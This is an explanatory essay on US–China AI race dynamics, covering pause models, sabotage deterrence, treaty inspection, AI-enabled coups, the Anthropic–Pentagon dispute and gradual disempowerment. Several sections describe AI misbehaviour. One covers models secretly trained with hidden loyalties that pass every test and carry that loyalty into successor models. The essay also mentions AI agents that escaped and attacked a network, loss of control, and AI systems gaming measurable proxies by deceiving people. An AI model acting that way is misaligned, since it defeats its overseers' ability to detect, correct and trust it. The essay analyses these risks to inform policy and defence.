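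Governments may also treat a foreign company's progress as progress by its home government. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers repeatedly linked the company's abilities to American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest quote. The link has since become more plausible, because the US government has awarded military AI contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

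### How AI could lead the United States and China into disaster

The state that is behind might try to catch up by taking fewer precautions. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the danger is greater the more each side minds losing. A government would mind losing very much if it feared for its country's survival.

A government that fears a rival's lead in AI might also attack. Some strategists think that powerful AI could give one country a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get its way in every area indefinitely. Patell and Guest doubt that this is possible, because the country would have to make itself safe from nuclear retaliation. But they worry that foreign governments might believe it is possible and attack before the United States could gain such an advantage.

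Nuclear weapons make a preventive war much less attractive. In Fearon's example, A had no reason to attack once war would do 25 worth of damage to each side, and a nuclear war would do far more damage than any territory is worth. The danger is greatest if a government thinks that AI is about to make its nuclear weapons useless, for instance by helping a rival to find all its submarines. Losing without a fight could then seem as bad to that government as war. Experts' estimates of this risk vary widely. Of the works that Patell and Guest compare, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, rates preventive conflict as more likely than any of the others do.

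A crisis could also escalate uncontrollably because military AI acts faster than people can. If one side's systems choose targets in seconds, the other side has a reason to stop waiting for human approval. The two sides' systems could then react to each other, as trading algorithms did in the 2010 flash crash, and the governments might not be able to reverse the damage.

### Deterrence by sabotage

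Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world through AI, and they want governments to make this threat explicit. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when they published this strategy.

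A state could begin by sabotaging a rival covertly, for example by corrupting a training run. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the rival's data centres or their power supplies, and finally bomb them.

In terms of Fearon's model, sabotage gives A an alternative to war. Suppose A can keep B's chance of winning at 0.4 by spending 5 on sabotage. A can then still hope for a settlement of about 60, which leaves it with 55 after subtracting the 5, compared with 50 from war or 20 from doing nothing. B also has less reason to start a project if it expects to lose it.

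But A has to know when to act. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states could miss a dangerous project or mistake a harmless one for a threat. Suppose one in 20 large AI projects is a real bid for dominance. If spies flag 90% of the real bids and 10% of the harmless projects, only about a third of the flagged projects will be real bids, and a government that sabotaged every flagged project would mostly hit harmless ones.

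Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney criticised the analogy with nuclear deterrence in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but states have no similarly clear sign that an AI project has gone too far. Sabotage may also not delay a project for long.

The more serious objection to sabotage is that it could escalate. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country would be an act of war, and the victim could not be sure that the attack would stop there. The threat of sabotage also encourages states to hide and protect their data centres. Rivals would then know less about those data centres and might strike sooner.

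History suggests that covert sabotage does not always escalate. The Stuxnet computer worm, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010 without starting a war. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and it kept enriching uranium.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have defended deterrence by arguing that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use" superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest reply that this overlooks the possibility that states could deliberately build trust. The threat of sabotage might give them time to do so, but it seems too unreliable to depend on for long.

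### Is there really a race?

Some researchers think that talk of a race is the main danger. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence that the Chinese government was trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. China's official plans put more weight on using AI throughout the economy. He warned that American talk of a race could undermine regulation and cooperation and provoke a real one.

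The American atomic bomb programme, like the "missile gap" described earlier, is a precedent for racing against an imagined lead. Fear of a German bomb drove the early programme, but in 1942 Germany gave up on building one quickly. The Americans carried on even after Allied investigators discovered in late 1944 how little the Germans had achieved, which shows that a race can continue after the reason for it has gone.

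Those who believe in the race point to what Chinese companies say and spend. Roussel and colleagues cite an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, about Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu. Shortly after campaigners called for a ban on superintelligence, Wu announced a plan to pursue it with more than $53 billion in investment. The article concluded that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Beijing could also adopt Wu's goal later, when Chinese companies would already have done much of the work.

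There is clearer evidence of a race between companies than of one between governments. The American government says openly that it is racing, but China's conduct is harder to interpret. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced the United States allows them to buy, because China was trying to build its own. A government in a desperate hurry would probably take the best chips it could get, but China may be preparing for a longer contest in which it does not want to depend on American suppliers.

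This uncertainty matters because the two governments may be in an assurance game. If officials on both sides hear every day that the other side will never stop, the governments will race even if neither wanted to at first.

### When would self-interest favour a moratorium?

Roussel and colleagues published a model in May 2026 to work out when a state would gain by pausing. In the model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause until it is safe. If a state that raced reaches superintelligence first, both states face a 15% chance of catastrophe, but there is no risk if a state that paused reaches it first.

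Winning safely is worth 1. In the harshest version, losing safely is worth 0, because the winner takes everything. Each state loses *C* in a catastrophe, so a *C* of 2 means that a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good.

Suppose the two states start with equal capabilities, and the more capable side usually wins. If both race or both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, its chance rises to 82%.

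With a *C* of 2, a state that races against a paused rival can expect 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 2), or about 0.45. It would get 0.5 by pausing too, so it has no reason to break a moratorium. But if the rival races, pausing brings −0.06 and racing brings 0.13, so it should race as well. Putting other values of *C* into the formulas gives these results:

| Cost of a catastrophe, *C* | What each state should do |
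|---|---|
| **1** | Race, whatever the rival does |
| **2** | Pause if it is at least 79% sure that the rival will pause |
| **3** | Pause if it is at least 48% sure |
| **5** | Pause if it is at least 20% sure |
| **10** | Pause, whatever the rival does |

A moratorium becomes possible at a *C* of about 1.6, and at about 8.9 pausing becomes the best choice whatever the rival does. These thresholds fall when losing is less bad, dropping to 0.8 and 5.9 if the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning.

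Human extinction would surely be more than nine times as bad as winning would be good, yet governments don't pause at once. One explanation is that they don't believe racing carries a 15% risk. Roussel and colleagues chose that figure after looking at surveys of researchers, who disagree widely. If the risk is 5%, a moratorium becomes possible only at a *C* of 2.9.

President Trump doubts the risk. On 26 September he compared warnings about AI to "hoaxes", among which he counted global warming, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Roussel and colleagues cite international summits and new AI safety institutes to argue that governments have become more worried since 2023, but Trump's remarks show that an election can reverse that trend.

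The model also assumes that a pause makes superintelligence completely safe. If safety research made little progress during the pause, states would gain less from waiting.

A large lead makes the leader more willing to stop than the laggard. Suppose the leader has a 90% chance of winning if both sides make the same choice. The leader should pause, even alone, once *C* reaches about 1. The laggard should keep racing until *C* reaches about 3.7, because racing is its only realistic hope of winning. Between those two values, the leader pauses while the laggard tries to overtake it.

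Trump sees America's lead in AI as a reason not to cooperate with China. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said in September. Xi Jinping, whose country is behind, has urged coordination on safety. Trump may suspect that China wants rules mainly to slow the United States down. But if the American lead is as large as he says, the United States could slow down with less risk of being overtaken than any other country would face.

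### Can a powerful state make a believable promise?

States that do not agree on a moratorium might still prevent a war over AI. Patell and Guest examine whether the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it had the power to do so. They call this a strategy of restraint.

The most obvious way for a government to reassure a rival is to make a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. But a country with overwhelming power might no longer care what others think, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. A rival that trusts the current president also may not trust the next one, or may expect power to corrupt both.

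Spending money to show good intentions works badly too. An aggressive country would be at least as willing to pay, because it has more to gain from keeping its rivals calm until it is ready.

A deposit that the country forfeits if it attacks has a better chance of working. In Fearon's example, suppose B has promised A 50. Once B has its AI, it could break the promise and take as much as 100, so the deposit would have to be worth at least 50. In practice, the deposit might need to be enormous. It could also stop deterring the country if AI made it so rich that it no longer missed the money.

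Patell and Guest also consider ways to make an attack impossible. For example, the United States could build AI systems that refused to help violate another country's sovereignty. But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone with access to a model's parameters can cheaply retrain it to comply. Each system would also have to refuse to help build a successor without the same limits. Rivals would need proof that the known systems had these limits and that no secret systems existed.

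These measures can work even if they are imperfect. In Fearon's example, A waits if it thinks the chance of a harmful shift in power is below 40%. If A thinks the AI has a 60% chance of working, B only has to persuade A that there is at least a one-in-three chance B would keep a promise to treat A as well as before. Patell and Guest similarly argue that a rival needs less reassurance if it doubts America's ability or desire to dominate it. They suggest combining several weak measures, including regular diplomacy, because together they might be enough.

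### What would a treaty have to count?

The most detailed proposal for stopping the race comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders believe that superintelligence built with current methods would cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty could last for decades, until researchers had shown over several years that they could solve alignment problems.

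The treaty would ban developers from training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be free of controls. The upper limit is low, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as many operations.

Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 chips would need about five years to reach the upper limit. A government would therefore need far more chips to cheat quickly, and a large collection is easier to find.

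Inspectors would have to keep track of several things at once:

| What they would count | Who would check, and how |
|---|---|
| **Chips that already exist** | Intelligence and police agencies would use sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections |
| **New chips** | The coalition would track them from the few factories that can make them |
| **Operations in each training run** | Coalition authorities would approve and monitor medium-sized runs |
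| **What the chips are doing** | Inspectors at data centres would check whether chips were training new models or running old ones |
| **Banned research** | Governments would interview researchers, gather intelligence and protect whistleblowers |

The treaty would help the United States and China each gather its own evidence, because neither would trust the other's word. They would not have to rely on a neutral inspectorate. Inspection could be useful even if it missed some cheating, because a state that greatly fears a catastrophe needs only modest confidence in its rival. But inspection would still have to catch large projects before they finished.

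The ban on research is the most controversial part. Scher and colleagues say they dislike it but think the treaty would fail without it. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need about 1.2 × 10²² in four years, barely above the level at which monitoring begins. If the trend continued, inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers.

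If a country broke the rules or refused to join, the coalition would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions. It could then disrupt that country's AI project by other means, so the treaty would keep something like MAIM's threat of sabotage. But the signatories would have agreed on the limits beforehand, and inspectors would give them better evidence of a violation.

Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, which is a reasonable worry given how much power it would give governments to monitor computers and scientists. They think an unrestrained race is worse, because it could leave a few people in control of superintelligence.

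Delay also makes the treaty harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues designed it to stop developers from training dangerous models. Once a model can do much of the work of AI research, inspectors also have to control how people use it. American companies already use their models for AI research, so Amodei has proposed a waiting period before each new model can help with it.

Export controls may also make inspectors' work harder. They slow China down for now, but they encourage it to make its own chips. Inspectors would then have to track a second supply chain, largely inside China.

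Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and propose building up to it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. The talks between the United States and China are only at the start of such a process.

### Where US-China talks stood in December 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In September, officials held the two countries' first AI dialogue under their existing trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

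At the Washington summit, the US and China agreed to hold another AI dialogue by November, set up a channel for discussing AI incidents, and sign a memorandum on preventing military crises. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts considered the working-level contacts important.

An incident channel could help when one side lacks information. If an American company's AI agents escaped and attacked a Chinese network, the way OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the US government could quickly tell China that it had not ordered the attack. The channel would do little about the commitment problem, because a government cannot prove over the phone what it will do once it has a large advantage.

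Trump rejected closer cooperation as soon as the summit ended. He said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he would "rather not integrate" its AI work with China's. He also said that working with Xi to govern AI would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

Trump's position in November was less clear. In Shenzhen he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026) reported him saying that he and Xi both wanted to cooperate on safety rules. The two statements are compatible if Trump would accept an arrangement with China but not a global one.

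The most specific result concerned weapons. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". In 2024, Xi and President Biden had agreed more narrowly that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The new agreement could reduce the danger of a crisis that moves too fast for people to stop, if both sides keep to it. But Bessent did not say what counts as a major action, or how much a human must do to be "involved". An officer who approves hundreds of targets an hour is involved but has no time to think about any of them. Each side would also find it hard to check how the other's commanders make decisions.

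Neither the incident channel nor the military agreement limits how capable either country's AI can become. Bessent said the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition". Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. The new rules also cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

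Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Analysts told CNA that the chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington could all strain the relationship (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026). If it worsens, the two governments may struggle to maintain even their new AI contacts.

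## Would it be safer if one actor won?

If governments cannot agree to stop racing, one country or company might try to get so far ahead that it no longer has to hurry. Or rival developers could merge into a single project before any of them builds AGI. Either way, one group would control the most powerful AI and face less pressure from competitors, but everyone else would depend on that group's judgement and goodwill.

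### The case for a single leader

A developer with a long lead can give up some of it to take more safety precautions, as the leader does in *Racing to the Precipice*. In Gan's model, a company with no competitors has the same reason to wait as several companies under a common rule.

More projects also mean more chances for something to go wrong. Suppose each project that builds a superintelligence has a 10% chance of losing control of it. With five projects, the chance that at least one loses control is 41%, if their chances are independent. The real increase would probably be smaller, because companies use similar methods and would tend to succeed or fail together.

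A government could supervise one project more easily than several, and would have fewer computer systems to protect from theft. The essay *AI centralization and the one ring* warns against a single project but concedes that decentralised development may make it harder to coordinate on high safety standards.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI voluntarily promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that a commission advising the US Congress went further in 2024, recommending a government programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb.

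### Would a merger slow the race?

Merging the American projects would end the race between them, but not necessarily the race with China. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, finds the overall effect unclear. Pooling the companies' chips might lengthen the American lead. But China might merge its own projects in response, or try to slow the Americans down by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

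A longer lead also helps only if the leader is willing to pause when it matters most. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China might find that politically difficult.

A merger would also end some useful competition. Rival companies have reasons to examine one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look more responsible. Security could get better or worse, because a single project could afford stronger defences but would attract more determined attacks.

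Forethought tentatively concludes that a single project would do more harm than good. Its main reason is that a small group could use the project to take power permanently.

### How a small group could seize power

Even dictators have needed many people to cooperate with them. In 1989, East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff and more than 170,000 informants to watch 16 million people. People can also refuse to cooperate. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to parliament, lawmakers voted down the declaration within hours. The country's Constitutional Court later partly credited soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

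Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers, intelligence analysts and civil servants, a leader can replace people who might refuse an illegal order with systems that obey. The leader could do this openly, presenting each replacement as a way to save money or keep up with a foreign military. This would become dangerous if the systems were loyal to the leader personally instead of to the law.

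A model's loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might have a model trained to serve him while behaving normally in every test. If the company used that model to help build the next one, the model could pass on its hidden loyalty. Armies and government agencies would buy the later models, which could all turn against their users at the same time. As AI does more of the AI research, fewer employees would be able to notice the hidden loyalty.

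A small group might also have sole access to a company's strongest models before their release. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei imagines a data centre that contains the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million working on military strategy, 10 million on weapons research and so on. A group that secretly directed such a workforce could use it to plan a coup, break into military networks or manipulate public opinion. If the workforce also sped up AI research, the group's advantage would grow.

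An elected president could use AI to take over without military force. AI could monitor opponents and run the civil service without staff who might object, and the president could still hold elections that nobody else could win.

### Who might do it?

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider both political leaders and the people who run AI projects. A head of state already commands the army and can order it to adopt AI systems, but usually has to get those systems from a company. The company's engineers might notice a request to make the systems personally loyal to the leader, and refuse or leak it.

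A company's leaders, by contrast, control how the models are trained but have no army. To take power, they would have to secretly train systems that the government buys to be loyal to them, gain control of weapons through cyberattacks, or become so rich and useful that officials stopped resisting them. Amodei compares this last possibility to the British East India Company, a business that acquired many of the powers of a state.

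Less famous officials could also be culprits. A general who oversees automated weapons, or an intelligence chief with private access to a powerful model, might act without the president's knowledge. An alliance between a head of state and a company leader may be the most dangerous, because each has powers the other lacks.

These scenarios are speculative. They require AI much more reliable than today's, and armed forces that have given it a great deal of control. But plotters would not have to replace every soldier with AI. Successful coups have often begun with a small part of the army, while the rest stayed in barracks because they thought resistance was hopeless.

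Competition offers some protection against a human seizure of power. If several companies have models of similar ability, one company's model can help to find a hidden loyalty in another's, and a government under attack can turn to another supplier. People who fear a seizure of power more than an accident therefore have the most reason to oppose a monopoly, while those who think humans are likely to lose control of AI altogether have more reason to accept one.

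### The Manhattan Trap

The argument for a national sprint to superintelligence usually begins with the fear that a rival will build it first. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, American leaders think they have a 90% chance of keeping a superintelligence under control. If they don't build one, they see a 20% chance that China will, and they consider being at China's mercy as bad as human extinction. By their estimates, building carries a 10% risk of the worst outcome and holding back carries a 20% risk, so they build.

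Katzke and Futerman do not dispute the fear, but they argue that the assumptions behind the sprint imply that it is extremely dangerous. The two assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive.

AI would give one actor a decisive advantage only if it improved in a sudden leap, because rivals could copy or interfere with gradual progress. It would also have to protect its owner from nuclear retaliation. Even with such an advantage, the winner would have to overcome three dangers.

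The first is a preventive war, for the reasons given in the previous section. The United States could avoid one in only a few ways:

- Its rivals might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then it would have no need to race them.
- It might keep the project secret, but huge data centres are hard to hide.
- Its rivals might expect to win, but then the race would be close and nobody would have time to spare for safety.

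This undermines the idea of a leader with a comfortable margin, because a lead that gave the United States time to work on safety would also give its rivals a motive to attack. Rivals could instead erase the lead by stealing the research, but if they cannot steal it, they have more reason to use force.

The second danger is loss of control. A sudden leap in ability would leave developers little time to check whether their safety methods still worked. If those methods failed, developers could lose control of a system able to defeat any army, including their own country's.

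Even if the country kept control of the system, the few people in charge of it would have the same decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners. Americans who raced to protect their democracy from China could lose it to this small group. Racing would make this more likely because the project would have to move quickly and in secret, without public debate.

The trap affects only people who assume that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman say that a country can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues note that Fearon, who developed the model of war described earlier, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from a superintelligence. If he is right, winning the race would be worth less than the racers believe.

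In the 10% and 20% example, holding back would become the safer option for the United States if an agreement with inspections cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5%. The example assumes that an American project would not cause a war. If the project added a 10% chance of a war as bad as the other outcomes, building would no longer be safer than holding back.

### When a government and its own companies disagree

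The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in early 2026 after a dispute over who decides how the military may use AI. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still banned the use of Claude for autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to require AI suppliers to permit any lawful use. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree, and Anthropic refused.

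The Pentagon could have simply stopped buying Claude. But Trump and Hegseth also ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) called the government's record justifying these measures "slim".

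Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a brief, and the courts reached different results:

- In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the measures were illegal. She wrote that they came from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government, according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. Her order left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.
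- In Washington, an appeals court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September. It upheld a decision to exclude Claude from the department's supply chain, and found "ample support" for the view that using Claude in its information systems created a security risk.

The rulings are less contradictory than they look, since a customer can have good reasons to avoid a product without having the right to punish its maker. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

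The government has a serious argument. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. An army also needs to know that its equipment will work, and one of the judges in Washington called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argued that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objected to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

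Anthropic's restrictions covered mass surveillance and weapons that fire without human soldiers, two of the tools that a government would need for an AI-enabled seizure of power. An "any lawful use" standard rules out only what the law already prohibits. Amodei points out that US agencies can already buy data that Americans have shared with private companies, and that AI can infer far more from it than human analysts could.

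But Anthropic's refusal could not keep these tools from the government for long. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the designation. When several companies sell similar models, a government can replace one that objects. A single company would be harder to replace, so its refusal would have more effect, but it would also have far more power over the government. Limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons would be more secure if they were set by law, because they would apply to every supplier and the public could influence them.

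The dispute also shows how an administration could punish a company by misusing a power to block dangerous models. Amodei wants the government to have this power. To guard against such misuse, he proposes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to limit it to four risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the others) and add protections against political favouritism. Without some power to block models, the government would have to trust companies to judge their own products.

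Government ownership would create a different conflict of interest. The US government took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel in 2025. If it took similar stakes in AI developers, it would profit when they grew quickly, so it might regulate them less strictly. If it took over a developer completely, the company could no longer refuse its demands.

### Comparing the remedies

Each of the main alternatives to a single winner reduces some risks and increases others.

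| Remedy | Risk it lowers | Risk it raises |
|---|---|---|
| **Several developers under a common rule** | Racing, and domination by one developer | The regulator may favour or punish particular companies, and thieves have more targets |
| **A joint international project** | Racing between the member states, and domination by one of them | Whoever captures the project has no equal, and countries left out may attack it |
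| **Shared access to the strongest models** | A small group's secret advantage | Criminals and terrorists may gain dangerous abilities |
| **Checks inside companies and the state** | Hidden loyalties and illegal orders | Urgent decisions take longer, and weak checks may give false reassurance |

A common rule offers much of the safety benefit of a monopoly, and each developer still has rivals who can expose its misconduct. But a national rule leaves out foreign developers.

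A joint project could include those foreign developers, depending on who joins. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers what would be desirable if the first AGI project might turn into a world government. It favours a temporary arrangement led by a coalition of democracies with fixed voting shares. Countries outside the coalition would receive major benefits and credible assurances that it would not violate their sovereignty later. The commitment problem would make those assurances hard to make credible, and China, which would have the most to fear, would be outside the coalition. Including China would ease that fear but give an authoritarian government a share of control.

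The host country could also use its police or army to seize the project's data centres. Members could place the computers in several countries so that no one government could run the system alone, but that would make the project slower and more expensive.

A developer could share its strongest models without giving them to everyone, by limiting access to courts, legislators, independent auditors and other companies. Amodei proposes that anyone facing legal action by the government should have AI at least as capable as the government's. Even a single project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. Forethought warns that such a policy would be easy to reverse, because the project could survive without it.

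Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers have their models audited for secret loyalties, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers. If an audit team has a 50% chance of finding a secret loyalty, three teams working independently would all miss it only one time in eight, but three teams using the same test might all miss it for the same reason. The person under suspicion also must not be able to choose the auditors.

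Amodei wants to ban governments from using fully autonomous weapons against people in their own country, and to let a court or legal panel switch such weapons off. A president who already controlled an automated army might ignore the court, so the switch would have to work without the president's cooperation. But an enemy that gained access to the switch could disarm the country in a war.

Several developers under a common rule, with independent audits and legal limits on military AI, look safer than one winner as long as the government can enforce the rule. If it cannot, and the developers race, the case for merging them becomes stronger. However, merging is much harder to undo than regulation. A government could still merge the companies if the rule failed, but it might be unable to break up a single project that already ran its weapons and had the only AI capable of stopping them.

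## Can catastrophe follow when nobody intends it?

Some researchers think that humanity could lose control of its future, or even die out, through the ordinary decisions of companies, officials and consumers. In their scenarios, nobody plots to seize power and no AI system has to rebel. Each decision benefits whoever makes it, but together the decisions lead to an outcome that hardly anyone would have chosen.

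### The production web

Andrew Critch, who co-wrote *TASRA*, told a story of this kind in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). It begins with software that reads a company's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff for them. Companies that keep human managers fall behind, so nearly every industry automates management, sometimes including the chief executive's job. One company then develops a version that does engineering, including upgrades to the management software.

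Automated companies can close deals faster with one another than with companies where a person has to approve each step. So those in materials, construction, property and utilities, and factories whose robots can build almost anything, begin to trade mostly among themselves. Critch calls this group a "production web" because it can keep running with no input from companies outside it.

For a while people do very well. Goods are cheap, and workers who lose their jobs get generous payoffs. This makes the companies hard to challenge in court, since antitrust cases depend mainly on showing harm to consumers. The companies stop using ordinary banks because the banks are too slow, so regulators lose the records they need to understand what is happening. Even board members cannot tell whether their companies still serve people or only keep them content.

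By the time people agree that the companies are pursuing harmful goals, they rely on those companies for basic needs and cannot shut down the well-defended factories. The companies, which no longer need to please anyone, gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines don't, and humanity dies out.

The later steps are harder to believe than the early ones, but companies could keep producing without human customers by selling to each other. A mine could sell ore to a steelmaker, which sells steel to a robot factory, which sells robots to the mine. Critch and Russell compare people who depend on such an economy to certain ants that feed on acacia trees until they can no longer digest anything else and then have to protect the trees. In their version, people might still be able to shut down this network of companies, but doing so would cause decades of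 hardship and possibly famine.

### A process that does not depend on who takes part

Critch retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In another, the banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand detailed reports instead of losing track. Some countries then relax their rules to attract automated companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to do the same or lose importance.

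Critch calls what they share a "robust agent-agnostic process". It is robust because it continues when something disturbs one participant, and agent-agnostic because it matters little who fills each role. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Different people may lead at different times. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere can even be easier than persuading one member to leave the group.

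Competition similarly keeps the production web from changing course, because a company that slows down to let people decide loses business to a faster one. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped develop the idea, wrote in a comment as tkgilbert that roles such as producer and consumer explain these outcomes better than the choices of particular firms. He would look at whether the market has monopolies, unions and effective regulation.

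This is a form of structural risk, so removing one bad actor may achieve little. Critch thinks that developers should still make each AI system safe, but that somebody also has to reduce the competitive pressure.

The idea also applies to war. Suppose two countries each build a system to detect attacks and threaten to destroy the other if attacked. A false alarm could start a war that kills everyone, whether software launches the missiles or officers launch them on its advice. Requiring a human to approve any launch would not remove the threats that make such a war possible.

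However, naming a process does not show how strong it is. The group on its way to the restaurant would turn back if it heard that the building was on fire. The production web scenario requires competition strong enough to keep companies and governments going even after many people have seen the danger.

### Getting what we can measure

Owners install the software to make money for themselves, so the story also lacks an explanation of why the software ends up harming them. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, suggested one in the first part of *What failure looks like* (2019).

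Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A political campaign can test thousands of messages and keep those that win votes for its candidate. It cannot use the same method to find out whether electing her would help to create the kind of society voters want. Christiano expects AI to make institutions much better at the first kind of task than at the second. They will therefore pursue proxies, measurable stand-ins for what people care about:

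| What people want | What an institution measures | What could happen |
|---|---|---|
| **Useful products** | Profit | Companies manipulate customers and win over their regulators |
| **Safety from crime** | Complaints and how safe people feel | Police suppress complaints and hide their failures |
| **Laws that solve problems** | Whether the laws seem to help | Persuasive stories make the real problems harder to see |
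| **Wealth they can use** | The value of their shares | Advisers convince investors that their money is having an effect when it is not |

People already game measures such as citation counts. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, points out that a researcher could collect more citations by publishing papers with errors, since others would cite those papers to correct them.

At first people notice these problems and improve the measures. If police record fewer crimes because victims find it harder to report them, a city can survey its residents instead. But as institutions become more complicated, people need AI to find the flaws, and they have to judge that AI by measurable results too. Christiano doubts there would be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. Many people would be getting richer, and a country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals.

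The first part of the essay doesn't require AI systems to seek influence of their own, as some do in the second part. It does require a failure of alignment, because an AI that aimed at what people really wanted would not deceive them to improve a score. Today's language models are useful for many tasks that nobody can score exactly, such as explaining both sides of an argument, which counts somewhat against Christiano's prediction. But developers train these models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and a high rating is itself a proxy for a good answer.

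### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues more broadly that economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they could not run without people. If AI replaces human labour, that reason disappears, even if each AI system does what its designers intended.

Workers can bargain because employers need them and they can strike or leave. They also influence what companies produce by spending their wages on things they want. If AI does the work more cheaply, most people lose their bargaining power and much of their influence as customers.

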